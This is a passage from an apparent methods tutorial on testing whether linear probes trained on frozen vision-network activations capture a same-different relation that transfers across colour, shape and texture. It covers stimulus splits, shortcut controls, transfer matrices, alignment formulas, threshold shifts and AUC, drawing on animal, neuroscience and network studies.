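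Most image networks have no input for a cue. A researcher could draw a frame around the picture to mean "compare the shapes", but a frozen network that wasn't trained on such frames would not process it as an instruction. The network would therefore fail under design C regardless of how it represents sameness.

Design B seems the best choice for the main score in this case. A probe that passes it cannot be relying on identical images or on colour alone. Passing supports the limited claim that the network has a signal that rises when the objects match on either dimension, but it doesn't show that the network can compare them on one dimension while ignoring the other. To test that, the researcher needs either a model that takes a question along with the picture or a network fine-tuned to follow a cue, though with fine-tuning she is no longer testing frozen activations.

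*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) describes a test on frozen networks that comes close to design B. The test compares two pictures that each show two shapes. In a "same" pair, the shapes stay in place but have new colours in the second picture. In a "different" pair, the shapes swap places or one of them changes. The test classifies a pair as "same" if the distance between the network's vectors for the two pictures is below a threshold.

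The written procedure requires new colours for "same" pairs but doesn't mention them for "different" pairs. Both kinds need them, because otherwise a change of colour would predict the label. The procedure also doesn't require the two shapes in a picture to differ. If they can be alike, a third of the swaps change nothing, and one "different" pair in six is mislabelled. Small gaps like these can move a score by several points.

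After training a probe on design B, the researcher can learn more by applying it to all four kinds of picture, made from the values she set aside. The detectors predict different patterns of scores:

| Signal | Both match | Only colour matches | Only shape matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image identity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
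| Cued relation, asked about colour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cued relation, asked about shape | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A real network could contain several of these signals at once. Suppose it has a colour-only signal and an equally strong counter. In the source of design B they rise and fall together, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights takes half of its score from each. "Same" pairs then score 1 and "different" pairs 0, with the threshold at ½. In the target the colours never match, so only the counter responds, and "same" pairs score ½, exactly on the threshold. With a little noise, half of them are misclassified and transfer accuracy is about 75%, although every "same" pair still scores higher than nearly every "different" one.

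The counter may also only measure overall resemblance, since objects that share a feature tend to have similar activations. The researcher can check this by comparing scores within the "different" pairs. If the probe scores red with orange higher than red with blue, and its score falls steadily as the colours get further apart, it is measuring resemblance. A signal for matching should give all clear mismatches about the same low score.

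The choice of design also matters for networks that learn the task. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained networks on several stimulus sets and tested each network on the other sets. It reports that fine-tuned vision transformers tend to compare colour or texture, and learn to compare shapes only if the training pictures lack both. If "same" objects in a set match in every respect, the researcher therefore cannot tell which comparison the network has learned.

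### Other shortcuts

Even a well-balanced set can contain cues that depend on the whole picture:

| Shortcut | How it predicts the label | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct colours | A colour match leaves one colour in the picture, a mismatch two | Use two-coloured objects, and reverse the colours on one of them for "different" |
| Total edge length | Mismatched shapes give middling totals, matched shapes high or low ones | Vary the size of each object separately |
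| Spacing | The drawing program may move objects further apart for one label than for the other | Choose the positions first, and use each layout for both labels |
| Near neighbours among the values | Red with orange resembles a match, and a new orange resembles an old red | Measure distances inside the network and replace values that are too close |

A detector that only counts colours would not transfer to shape in any of the three designs, because it behaves like the colour-only detector. A detector that responds to variety in general is a problem, because it would respond to a second outline as well as to a second colour. Katz and colleagues describe experiments in which pigeons saw arrays of 16 icons and chose "different" less often as more of the icons repeated. When the arrays were reduced to two icons, the birds performed at chance or chose "same", which suggests that they had learned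 to respond to the amount of variety. Katz and colleagues therefore recommend displays of exactly two items. This reduces the variety cue but does not remove it, because two colours are still more varied than one.

With two-coloured objects, the researcher can remove differences in overall colour content from the source pictures. A "same" picture might show two discs that are both red above and blue below, and a "different" picture would turn one of them upside down. Both pictures then contain the same two colours in the same amounts. This changes the dimension slightly, from colour to the arrangement of colours, and the researcher should report that change.

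Balancing the values equalises the average total edge length in "same" and "different" pictures, but not the spread. With sides of 28 pixels, a square has a perimeter of 112 and an equilateral triangle has a perimeter of 84, so two squares total 224, two triangles 168, and one of each 196. A unit that responds most to totals near 196 would detect every "different" pair. With four shapes the totals overlap, but their variance is still three times as large in "same" pictures as in "different" ones.

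Such a unit might even transfer from colour. On a white background, yellow has a fainter outline than blue, so mismatched colours also give a middling total edge strength. Varying each object's brightness as well as its size makes such transfer less likely.

Spacing matters because networks learn to use it easily. In the same-object experiments, distance alone separated the two kinds of patch pair fairly well. If each layout appears in one "same" and one "different" picture, the positions cannot predict the label.

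A network may arrange colours differently from the way people see them, so the researcher cannot judge by eye which colours are neighbours. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compares distances between colours in eleven frozen networks with distances in CIELAB, a colour space designed to approximate the differences that people perceive. It also measures whether pictures of a colour lie closer to others of the same category than to the nearest other category. Before fixing the split, the researcher can take a similar approach by showing the network each colour on single objects, with the usual noise and changes of position, and measuring the distances between the resulting vectors. If two colours are barely further apart than two pictures of one colour, she replaces one of them.

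A researcher can also check after the test whether resemblance to the training items explains success on new ones. Katz and colleagues compared the animals' accuracy on new pictures with people's ratings of how similar those pictures were to the training items, and found little or no correlation. For a probe, the researcher can compare accuracy on each new pair with the pair's distance from the nearest training values in the network's activations. If the probe succeeds only on pairs close to familiar ones, it is probably generalising by resemblance.

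### Running the split on pixels and single objects

Besides the untrained copy of the network, two more baselines test the finished set. The first is a linear probe on raw pixels instead of activations. Two objects that don't overlap contribute separately to the pixel values, so this probe cannot exceed 75% accuracy if the set is balanced. If it does, or if its mean score differs between held-out "same" and "different" pictures, some single value or position probably occurs more often with one label. The probe would not detect the number of colours or the spread in edge length, because neither is a sum of separate contributions. The second baseline, a small classifier with a hidden layer, can test for these using either the pixels or the measurements themselves as input.

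For the other baseline, the researcher shows the network each object alone, in its position in the full picture. She concatenates the two vectors and trains the same linear probe on them. Because the network processes the objects separately, the 75% limit applies too, and a higher score points to an imbalance in the stimuli.

She can also measure the similarity of the two single-object vectors in each pair, set a threshold on the source feature and apply it to the target feature. In design A this will often succeed, because two nearly identical objects have nearly identical vectors whichever feature she is testing. If it also succeeds in design B, ordinary resemblance is enough to produce transfer on these stimuli. A probe on the full pictures may then be using the same resemblance, so its success is weak evidence of a separate signal for sameness.

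### How networks fared on stricter splits

The evidence that splits change the conclusion comes mostly from networks trained on the task itself. *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties* (Kellman, Baker and colleagues, 2025) offers a particularly direct comparison, giving people and a *twin network* the same problem. A twin network passes two objects through two copies of one network and compares the results. Kellman and colleagues built theirs from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, after earlier studies had found that ordinary networks of this type were poor at same-different judgements.

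The objects could match or differ in colour, texture or shape. In each of three conditions, two of these dimensions were relevant, and a "same" pair could match on either one. People had 256 training trials. They learned better when shape was relevant, while the network learned better when shape was irrelevant.

People and the network differed more on new values of the trained dimensions. People were right about 80% of the time, slightly more than at the end of training. The network's best score was 62%, for colour and texture, and it scored no higher than 55% on anything else. A researcher who tested the network only on a new dimension might have blamed its failure on the change from colour to shape, when it already failed on new colours. However, people have a lifetime of practice at comparing things, and AlexNet is a weak representative of present-day networks.

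Older work on whole families of pictures shows how misleading a test can be when its pictures are too similar to the training pictures. Much of it used the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems from 2011. The first problem shows two random closed outlines and asks whether they are identical apart from their position. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) found that small convolutional networks, the standard image networks of the time, did worse on same-different problems than on problems about spatial arrangement. It also pointed out that the SVRT's improvised method of drawing outlines made it impossible to measure how much the pictures varied. Larger networks later solved the first problem, but the test pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures.

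Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, kept the rule and changed the drawings. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 28,000 of the original pictures and then tested it on nine new sets:

| New test sets | What the objects look like | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, regular, open | Thin black outlines of polygons, closed or with a gap | Above 0.8 |
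| Wider line, scrambled | Thicker outlines; a polygon next to its own rearranged pieces | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Random colour, filled, lines, arrows | Coloured outlines, solid shapes, bent lines, arrows | 0.7 or below |

The network scored above 0.9 on new pictures in the original style, so its success depended on how closely the test pictures resembled the training pictures. Puebla and Bowers then trained networks on all ten styles together and tested them on four more, bringing the number of new test distributions to thirteen. The four were rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The AUC was between 0.7 and 0.8 on rectangles and lower on the other three.

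The connected squares differed from the bent lines in the training set by one added horizontal stroke, but that stroke made the networks label many "different" pairs "same". The same networks could tell almost perfectly, in every new style, whether the lower object was to the left or right of the upper one, so they evidently located the objects well enough but failed to compare them.

Later networks have done better on the thirteen sets. Puebla and Bowers tested six architectures in 2023, several with special mechanisms for attention or memory, and none generalised to every set. Kolner, Ortner and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, report average accuracies of 71.2% for a ResNet, 79.8% for the best earlier network and 89.6% for their own, which processes a sequence of small regions together with their locations. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*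 (2025) reports that convolutional networks which fail after ordinary training can generalise after meta-learning, which trains them on many small tasks so that they learn to adapt to new ones. The failures of 2022 were therefore due at least as much to the training method as to the type of network.

Kolner and colleagues' network did worst on two sets, straight lines and rectangles. The "different" objects in these sets can differ by only four pixels in length, and Kolner and colleagues note that some pairs may be hard even for people to tell apart. A low score on a target set like these could arise because the network can't detect such small differences, and have little to do with the same-different relation.

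Lepori and colleagues' fine-tuned vision transformers show how far apart a mild split and a severe one can be. They trained one group of networks on only 32 of the 256 combinations of colour and shape. All five pretrained networks did at least as well on unseen combinations as on the ones from training, with accuracies between 94.7% and 98.5%. They then took networks trained on all 256 combinations and tested them on realistic pictures of three-dimensional objects on a table, with random rotations and varied textures:

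| Pretraining | New pictures in the training style | Realistic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 99.5% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet category labels | 97.5% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 95.6% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 98.0% | 52.4% |

The first column alone would have suggested that all five had learned much the same thing. CLIP stands out in the second, but it isn't clear why, because the realistic pictures introduced new objects, textures, lighting and viewpoints all at once, and any of these could have caused the other four to fail. Passing a split that changes only one property is weaker evidence of generalization, but a failure is easier to explain.

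### How many values the source needs

A source with only four colours may be too small to reveal a general relation. Katz and colleagues tested this in animals by varying the number of training pictures. Monkeys and pigeons saw two pictures at once, and had to touch or peck the lower picture if the two matched and a white rectangle if they didn't. Training began with eight pictures. Once an animal had learned them, it took a transfer test with new pictures. The researchers then doubled the training set repeatedly, to 128 pictures for monkeys and 1,024 for pigeons.

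Transfer improved as the training set grew. Rhesus and capuchin monkeys did as well on new pictures as on old ones by the time the set reached 128 pictures, and pigeons did by 256. Other pigeons that had the same amount of training and the same tests, but kept the original eight pictures, showed no transfer. More practice therefore could not explain the improvement, and researchers who had stopped at eight pictures would have concluded that pigeons cannot learn the relation.

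For a probe, this means that adding more pictures doesn't make up for having few values. The 5,760 pictures in the colour-to-shape test contain only four training colours. The comparison with animals is loose, since training a probe doesn't change the network, and a few values could in principle be enough to find a strong general signal. But with only 12 ordered mismatches to separate from four matches, many other directions in the activations may separate them equally well on the source feature.

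Trained networks also vary in how many items they need to generalize. Kolner and colleagues trained networks on same-different problems made from five written characters and tested them on 95 others from the same set. Their own network reached 97.7% after 40 training examples, while a ResNet reached 66.6%.

The researcher can measure how transfer depends on the number of source colours by keeping the target fixed and training separate probes on two, three and four colours, with the same total number of pictures each time. If transfer is still rising at four, a low score may only mean that the source had too few colours, and she should add more before treating the score as a failure of the network.

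## Computing the transfer score

Suppose a probe trained on colour pairs classifies 74% of shape pairs correctly. That may be the best any linear probe could do on those shapes, or far below it. The figure also depends on which layer the researcher chose and where the probe's threshold falls among the scores for the shape pairs. She therefore has to settle these choices in advance and report several numbers together.

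### The transfer matrix

The procedure below adds texture to colour and shape, and splits the values of each dimension into four for training and four for testing, as before:

1. For each dimension, make training and test pictures and label them by whether the objects match on it.
2. Choose the layer and the penalty on large weights using only the source's training pictures.
3. Fit one probe per dimension, then leave its weights and constant alone.
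4. Apply every probe to the test pictures of every dimension.
5. Repeat everything with other random seeds and other divisions of the values.

The accuracies form a matrix with a row for each training dimension and a column for each test dimension. Each diagonal cell gives a probe's accuracy on new values of the dimension it was trained on, which is the target ceiling for that column. Accuracies within a column are directly comparable because all the probes classify the same test pictures. With shuffled labels, every cell should be near 50%.

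An imaginary network shows why she needs the whole matrix. It has a general signal that rises by 1 when the objects match on any one dimension. It also has a signal for colour matches alone that rises by 3, and one for texture matches alone that rises by 1, but no separate signal for shape. Noise with a standard deviation of ¼ affects every direction equally. As in design B, the objects never match on the irrelevant dimensions. Each probe points from the average "different" activations to the average "same" activations, and its threshold lies midway between the two groups of test pictures. The accuracies are then:

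| Trained on | Tested on colour | Tested on shape | Tested on texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 74% | 74% |
| Shape | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Texture | 92% | 92% | 100% |

Transfer looks mediocre from colour to shape but nearly perfect from shape to colour in the same network. The colour probe gives the colour signal three times as much weight as the general signal, and the colour signal is only noise on shape pictures. The shape probe could learn only from the general signal, which works for every dimension. The average of the two directions, 86%, doesn't describe either one, so she should report both scores.

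*Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech* (2026) gives a similar explanation for decoders trained on neural activity. It treats imagined speech as planning alone, mimed speech as planning plus movement, and speech aloud as both plus sensory feedback. A decoder learns only the directions useful in its training condition, so how well it transfers depends on how much of the activity in the new condition lies along those directions.

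To choose the layer in step 2, the researcher can fit the probe on two of the four training colours, check it on the other two, and repeat this for all six choices of two colours. If she instead picked the layer with the best transfer, luck would raise the score. For example, if true transfer were 50% at each of 24 layers and each measurement had an independent error of about 3 points, the best layer would show about 56% on average. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. She can still plot transfer at every layer, provided the main score comes from the layer she chose in advance.

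The best layer for colour may come before the network has compared the shapes, so the ceiling for a colour probe tested on shape should come from a shape probe at the same layer. Any gap between this ceiling and the ceiling at the best layer for shape is also worth reporting. A transferred probe can occasionally beat the ceiling, because the source feature's training pictures may be cleaner than the target's.

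### Cross-condition generalisation

Neuroscientists use a closely related test. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neural activity in monkeys that saw one of four pictures and had to hold or release a button. Correct responses to two of the pictures earned a reward. The task alternated without warning between two contexts, which differed in the correct response to each picture and in which pictures were rewarded. Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, and the pictures don't show which context is current.

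To test whether the neurons represented the context in a form that generalised, they trained a linear decoder to tell the contexts apart in some conditions, such as the rewarded ones, and tested it in the others. They averaged its accuracy over all the ways of choosing training and test conditions, and called the result *cross-condition generalisation performance*. Ordinary cross-validation is a much easier test. As *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains, it trains and tests the decoder on trials from every condition, so the decoder only has to generalise to new trials.

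The two measures can give very different results. Shortly after a picture appeared, an ordinary decoder could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. Bernardi and colleagues explain that if each condition evokes an arbitrary pattern in many neurons, a linear decoder can separate almost any four conditions from the other four without finding anything the four have in common.

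They saw the same thing in a small simulated network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was larger than 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A decoder could read all 35 from the network's last hidden layer almost perfectly, but only the two groupings the network had been trained on generalised across conditions better than random patterns would.

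In the same-different test, the relation replaces the context and the dimension replaces the reward. A diagonal cell tests generalisation to new values, and the other cells test generalisation to a new condition. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, argue that how to interpret a decoder depends on how far it has generalised, and they recommend training in one domain and testing in another to look for invariance. With three dimensions, the researcher can also train one probe on colour and texture together and test it on shape. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a scheme of this kind, training the decoder on three of the four conditions on each side of a division and testing it on the fourth.

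### Seeds and intervals

When conditions have arbitrary patterns, a decoder tends to put all the pictures from a new condition on the correct side or all of them on the wrong side. A single test can therefore score far above or below 50%, however many trials it includes. The same can happen with a probe and a handful of shapes.

Suppose the probe is right on 70% of 5,760 test pictures. If the researcher counts each picture as an independent observation, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points. But the pictures contain only four shapes. She might group the pictures by the shape on the left and find accuracies of 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%. If she treats these four shapes as a sample of the shapes she could have used, the standard error is about 6.5 points.

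The researcher should therefore resample the items as well as the images when she computes her intervals. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) did this in *How are linear representations learned?* to compare two visual areas in monkeys. In each of 500 rounds, they drew eight objects per category with replacement, then drew images of each of those objects. For same-different pairs, the researcher resamples the shapes and keeps the pairs that the chosen shapes form. She should calculate transfer accuracy and the ceiling on the same resample, so that the interval for the difference between them accounts for some shapes being easier than others.

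Resampling four shapes with replacement will be crude, because it gives only 35 different collections, and four of these contain a single shape and so have no mismatches. Repeating the test over the 70 possible divisions of the values is more informative, although the divisions overlap and so aren't 70 independent experiments.

She should also report the results for each seed separately. If she trained the networks herself, each seed gives a different network, and an average could hide a mix of networks that transfer well and networks that don't. Bernardi and colleagues saw considerable variation between training runs when they simulated the monkeys' task, and only some runs reproduced the main geometry of the recordings. A published network is usually available as a single trained copy. Varying the probe's seed then shows how stable the measurement is, but not whether another network trained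 the same way would behave the same.

### From alignment to accuracy

Yang and colleagues derived a formula that connects transfer accuracy to the geometry of the activations. They train a classifier to tell red squares from red circles, then test it on blue ones. Here the relation (same or different) replaces shape and the dimension replaces colour.

Let *u*ₛ be the average activation for "same" pictures in the source minus the average for "different" pictures. Let *u*ₜ be the corresponding difference in the target. The *alignment* α is the cosine of the angle between them:

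*α = (u*ₛ *· u*ₜ*) / (‖u*ₛ*‖ ‖u*ₜ*‖)*

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. An alignment of 1 means the two directions are identical, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

The probe's weight vector *w* is *u*ₛ scaled to length 1, so a picture's score is its position along the source direction. In the target, the average scores for "same" and "different" pictures lie *w · u*ₜ apart, which equals *‖u*ₜ*‖α*. If the threshold is midway between them, each average is at a distance of *‖u*ₜ*‖α/2* from it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the target scores within each class. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share that falls on the wrong side of the threshold is

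*error ≈ Φ(−(‖u*ₜ*‖/2σ) · α)*

where *Φ(x)* is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The fraction *‖u*ₜ*‖/2σ* measures how clearly the target separates "same" from "different", and α determines how much of that separation the source probe can use. Accuracy is one minus the error:

| Alignment α | Accuracy when ‖*u*ₜ‖/2σ = 2 | Accuracy when ‖*u*ₜ‖/2σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | Above 99.9% |
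| 0.5 | 84% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.25 | 31% | 16% |

An accuracy of 84% can therefore come from an alignment of 0.5 or 0.25. Comparing the accuracy with its ceiling doesn't help much to tell these cases apart. If the spread is the same in all directions, the ceilings are 98% and just under 100% respectively, so the probe achieves about 70% of the possible improvement over chance in both cases. The researcher has to calculate α from the activations.

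The formula also accounts for the imaginary network's lopsided matrix. The alignment between colour and shape is 0.32 in both directions, because a cosine doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. But a colour match moves the activations by 3.16, while a shape match moves them by only 1. With σ at ¼, *‖u*ₜ*‖/2σ* is 2 when shape is the target and 6.3 when colour is. Multiplying by the alignment gives 0.63 and 2, so the accuracy is 74% for shape and 98% for colour.

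In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier formula of the same form on neurons. They studied monkeys choosing between gambles on the left and right of a screen, and divided the neural signal for a gamble's value into a part common to both sides, of length *d*ₗ, and a part specific to each side, of length *d*ₙ. The alignment between the two sides is then *d*ₗ²/(*d*ₗ² + *d*ₙ²), so it equals ½ if the two parts have the same length. From these lengths and the noise, they predicted how often a decoder trained on left-hand gambles would fail on right-hand ones. In all five brain regions, the predictions were nearly identical to the errors of a real decoder. This is good evidence that the approximation works on real activity, though they tested it only on value and position, with no relation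 between items.

Transfer accuracy can fall well below 50%. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on activity in the monkey visual area V4 to tell objects with limbs from objects without. They trained the probes on man-made objects (tables and boats) and tested them on natural ones (animals and fruit), and also did the reverse. Accuracy averaged 37% over the two directions, compared with 60% in IT, a later visual area. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports 32% accuracy for a decoder trained on a person's own position in a chase game and tested on the position of the prey the person wasn't chasing. It attributes this to an inverted decoding axis. A same-different probe with such a score would tend to label matching pairs "different", so the researcher should report the score without rounding it up to chance and use a two-sided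 significance test.

### Estimating the alignment

With a limited number of pictures, noise in the two directions pulls the measured alignment towards zero. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, each with a noise standard deviation of 1, and *u*ₛ and *u*ₜ are identical vectors of length 2, so their true cosine is 1. The measured cosine will be about 0.8 with 2,000 pictures per label in both source and target, and about 0.29 with 200 per label.

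Noise in the source direction also lowers transfer accuracy, because the probe points partly in a random direction. Johnston and colleagues include this effect in their prediction by adding the uncertainty of the averages to the side-specific part of the signal.

They also estimated a *noise ceiling*, the alignment they would measure if the true directions were the same. They resampled the left-hand trials many times, calculated the left-hand direction from each resample, and compared these directions with one another. They did the same for the right-hand trials. The alignment between left and right was below this ceiling in every region and above zero in all but one. However, resamples of the same trials share part of their noise, which makes the ceiling too high. A researcher with plenty of pictures can avoid this by splitting the source pictures into two separate halves, calculating the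 source direction from each, and taking the cosine between the two directions. For a fair comparison, the source-target cosine should be calculated from halves of the same size.

The score also depends on which vectors are compared. To compute their *parallelism score*, a measure of alignment, Bernardi and colleagues tried every way of pairing the conditions and kept the highest cosine. In a same-different test, the dimensions already determine the pairing, so picking the highest value would only inflate the result.

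The weights of a fitted probe are not a safe substitute for *u*ₛ, because common linear probes, such as logistic regression, adjust their weights to the noise as well as the signal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give an example with two measurements, one containing signal and noise and the other only noise. If the noise in the two is correlated, a decoder gives the second a negative weight to cancel some of the noise in the first.

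This adjustment can reduce transfer accuracy even when the alignment is perfect. Suppose the two classes lie two standard deviations apart in the first measurement, and the noise correlation is 0.8. A probe that points along *u*ₛ is right 84% of the time, and one that also cancels noise is right 95% of the time. If the correlation in the target is −0.8, the second probe's weights add noise instead of removing it, and its accuracy drops to 72%, while the first probe's stays at 84%. For a fitted probe, researchers can still use the formula by replacing *‖u*ₜ*‖α* with *w · u*ₜ, where *w* is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and measuring σ along *w*. Reporting the result alongside α separates a change in the signal from a change in the noise.

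### Threshold shifts and AUC

The formula assumes that the threshold lies midway between the target classes, but the probe's constant comes from the source. Pictures of grey figures differ from pictures of coloured discs in many ways unrelated to matching. If these differences have a component along *w*, they add the same amount to every target score. Yang and colleagues remove this *threshold shift* in their derivation by measuring each score from the midpoint of the two target averages. Computing this midpoint requires the target labels.

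Let *m* stand for *(‖u*ₜ*‖/2σ)α*, the distance from each class average to the midpoint in standard deviations. If all the target scores shift by *s* standard deviations, accuracy on a balanced set is

*½[Φ(m + s) + Φ(m − s)]*

The AUC depends only on the difference between the scores of a random "same" pair and a random "different" pair. This difference has an average of *2m* and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is *Φ(√2 · m)*. The shift cancels out. With *m* = 2:

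| Shift in standard deviations | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.998 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.998 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.998 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.998 |
| 4 | 51% | 0.998 |

In the last row, the average scores for "same" and "different" pairs are 6 and 2 standard deviations above the threshold. The probe therefore labels nearly everything "same" and is right about half the time, although it ranks the pairs almost perfectly. A researcher who reported only accuracy would conclude that nothing had transferred. If the alignment is positive and both classes have the same spread, shifting both classes by the same amount can't push accuracy on a balanced set below 50%, so such a shift can't explain the score of 32%.

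A shift in scores leaves the AUC unchanged only if it affects all target pictures equally. If half of the target pictures, such as those with large shapes, score four standard deviations higher than the rest, the AUC can be 0.998 within each half but about 0.87 for the two halves together. It is therefore worth calculating the AUC for each target shape or layout as well as for the whole set.

The simplest fix is *recentring*, which subtracts the average target score from every target score. If half of the target pairs match, this average lies midway between the two classes, and she can calculate it without labels. Recentring would also fix the earlier case in which a network's colour-only signal disappeared in the target and left the "same" pairs exactly on the threshold.

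Recentring is fair if the researcher is testing whether the source *direction* separates "same" from "different" in the target, and if she takes the average from target pictures that she doesn't use for scoring. It isn't fair if she wants to claim that the probe works on the target unchanged, because a detector in practical use receives pairs in unknown proportions, often one at a time. Recentring also requires some knowledge of the labels, because she has to know that the set is balanced. If only 20% of the pairs she recentres on match, the average score is too close to the "different" class, and with *m* = 2, accuracy on a balanced test set falls from 98% to 89%. Choosing the threshold that gives the highest target accuracy is a different procedure, because it trains part of the probe on target labels.

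A researcher who recentres should report the accuracy with and without recentring, the AUC, and the size of the shift in standard deviations. She should also say which pictures she used to compute the average and what share of them matched.

Researchers can also recentre by accident. They often standardise activations before fitting a probe, subtracting each activation's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Doing this separately for the target removes the threshold shift. It also changes the relative weight of the activations, so the AUC may change too. For an unadjusted transfer score, both the average and the standard deviation should come from the training set alone. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* follows this procedure, and Johnston and colleagues fitted all their preprocessing in the same way.

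### Nonlinearities, alignment and transfer in DINOv3 and Gemma 4

The alignment also depends on where within a layer the researcher reads the activations. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total. For two families of such functions, Yang and colleagues proved that the function multiplies the alignment by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can't increase a positive alignment. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks and assumes a particular symmetry in how the two concepts are encoded.

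Yang and colleagues then tried to raise the alignment in two pretrained transformers, which satisfy neither condition. In the last block before the point where they read the activations, they replaced the nonlinear function GELU (a smooth version of the function that sets negative inputs to zero) with one that returns its input unchanged or, in some designs, with a linear approximation.

The first model was DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a vision transformer with 24 layers. The experiment used 4,000 pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres to measure the alignment between the cube-sphere direction for red objects and the one for blue objects. Removing the nonlinearity raised the alignment or left it unchanged in every layer. Probe accuracy was not reported for this model, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe would transfer better without the nonlinearity.

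For Gemma 4 E2B, a language model, they measured both. They used 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 translated word pairs for each, and removed the nonlinearity from the final block. A logistic regression probe learned to tell the two languages apart on 40 word pairs, and they tested it on the other 40:

| Final block of Gemma 4 E2B | Mean cosine between word-pair differences | Probe accuracy on new words |
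|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.207 | 94.4% |
| Nonlinearity removed | 0.242 | 95.3% |

The cosine rose for all 18 language pairs. Accuracy rose or stayed the same for 17 of them and fell from 85.0% to 83.8% for the French-Spanish pair.

Yang and colleagues got the cosine of 0.207 by taking the difference between the two words in each translated pair, then averaging the cosines between these individual differences. Much of each difference is specific to its word, so this average can be low even though the probe is right 94% of the time. The α in the formula uses class averages instead, in which most of that variation cancels. If all the differences have the same length, the cosine between the averages of two separate sets of 40 would be about 0.91 with the block unchanged and 0.93 with the nonlinearity removed. Because these values are so close, a gain in accuracy of only one point is unsurprising.

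The Gemma experiment tested a smaller step than a same-different transfer test does, because the new words changed the values but not the concept. Removing a nonlinearity is risky for sameness, because the nonlinearity may be the step that combines the two items. The researcher can check for this by recalculating the source accuracy and the target ceiling after the change. The altered network's activations are not the ones it would produce in normal use, so its transfer score belongs in a separate row from the original network's score.

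## What a high transfer score shows

Suppose a probe trained on colour pairs also classifies most shape pairs correctly. By itself, this score supports only two conclusions. For both features, "same" pictures tend to lie further than "different" pictures along the single direction in the activations that the probe reads. The probe also can't have relied only on particular colours, because the colours in the shape pictures are new and don't predict whether the shapes match.

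A researcher might want to conclude that the network represents sameness invariantly, but that could mean any of three things:

| Claim | What it means | Status after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant readout | The probe gives a colour match and a shape match the same score | Needs a separate check |
| Invariant activations | Nothing in the activations reveals the colours, the shapes or the dimension that matches | Usually false |
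| One general relation | The network makes a single comparison that works for any dimension | Open, even after several successes |

### Predicting the dimension from the score

High transfer accuracy only requires the scores to fall on the correct side of the threshold. An invariant readout must also give colour matches and shape matches the same scores. To check this, the researcher takes held-out "same" pictures, half with matching colours and half with matching shapes, and tries to predict the dimension (colour or shape) from the probe's score alone. She then repeats the test with "different" pictures. If the readout is invariant, she will be right about half the time for both the "same" and the "different" pictures.

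The imaginary network behind the transfer matrix, with its general signal and its extra signals for colour and texture, shows how transfer can succeed without invariance. Its three probes give these results:

| Trained on, tested on | Score rise, trained dimension | Score rise, tested dimension | Transfer accuracy | Dimension predicted from "same" scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, texture | 1.00 | 1.00 | 98% | 50% |
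| Texture, shape | 1.41 | 0.71 | 92% | 92% |
| Colour, shape | 3.16 | 0.32 | 74% | Nearly 100% |

The texture probe transfers to shape with 92% accuracy, but its score also depends on which feature matches. A texture match raises the score twice as much as a shape match does, so a cut-off halfway between the average scores for the two kinds of match also separates them with 92% accuracy. Only the shape probe has a readout that is invariant to which feature matches.

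If the dimension can be predicted from the scores within both labels, and the scores differ between dimensions by the same amount in each, the cause is a threshold shift, which recentring removes. If it can be predicted only among the "same" pictures, the strength of the match signal depends on the dimension. In Design B, the objects never match on the irrelevant feature, so the "different" pictures mismatch on both colour and shape whichever dimension the researcher is testing. If she draws all the pictures from the same values, this design can therefore show only the second kind of difference. She should also compare the spread of the scores, since two sets can have the same average but different spreads.

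### What remains in the activations

A probe's output can stay the same even when the activations it reads change. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes for six colours in three vision language models. The probes read the activations where each model passes image information to its language component. On newly generated test pictures, their accuracy was 100% for Qwen, 99.8% for InternVL and 99.6% for Gemma.

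A same-different probe's score could be completely independent of colour even if the activations encode colour, because the probe reads one direction and colour can occupy others. Such a score would show that the activations contain a direction whose same-different signal doesn't depend on colour, but not that the activations as a whole are invariant to colour.

### One relation or several

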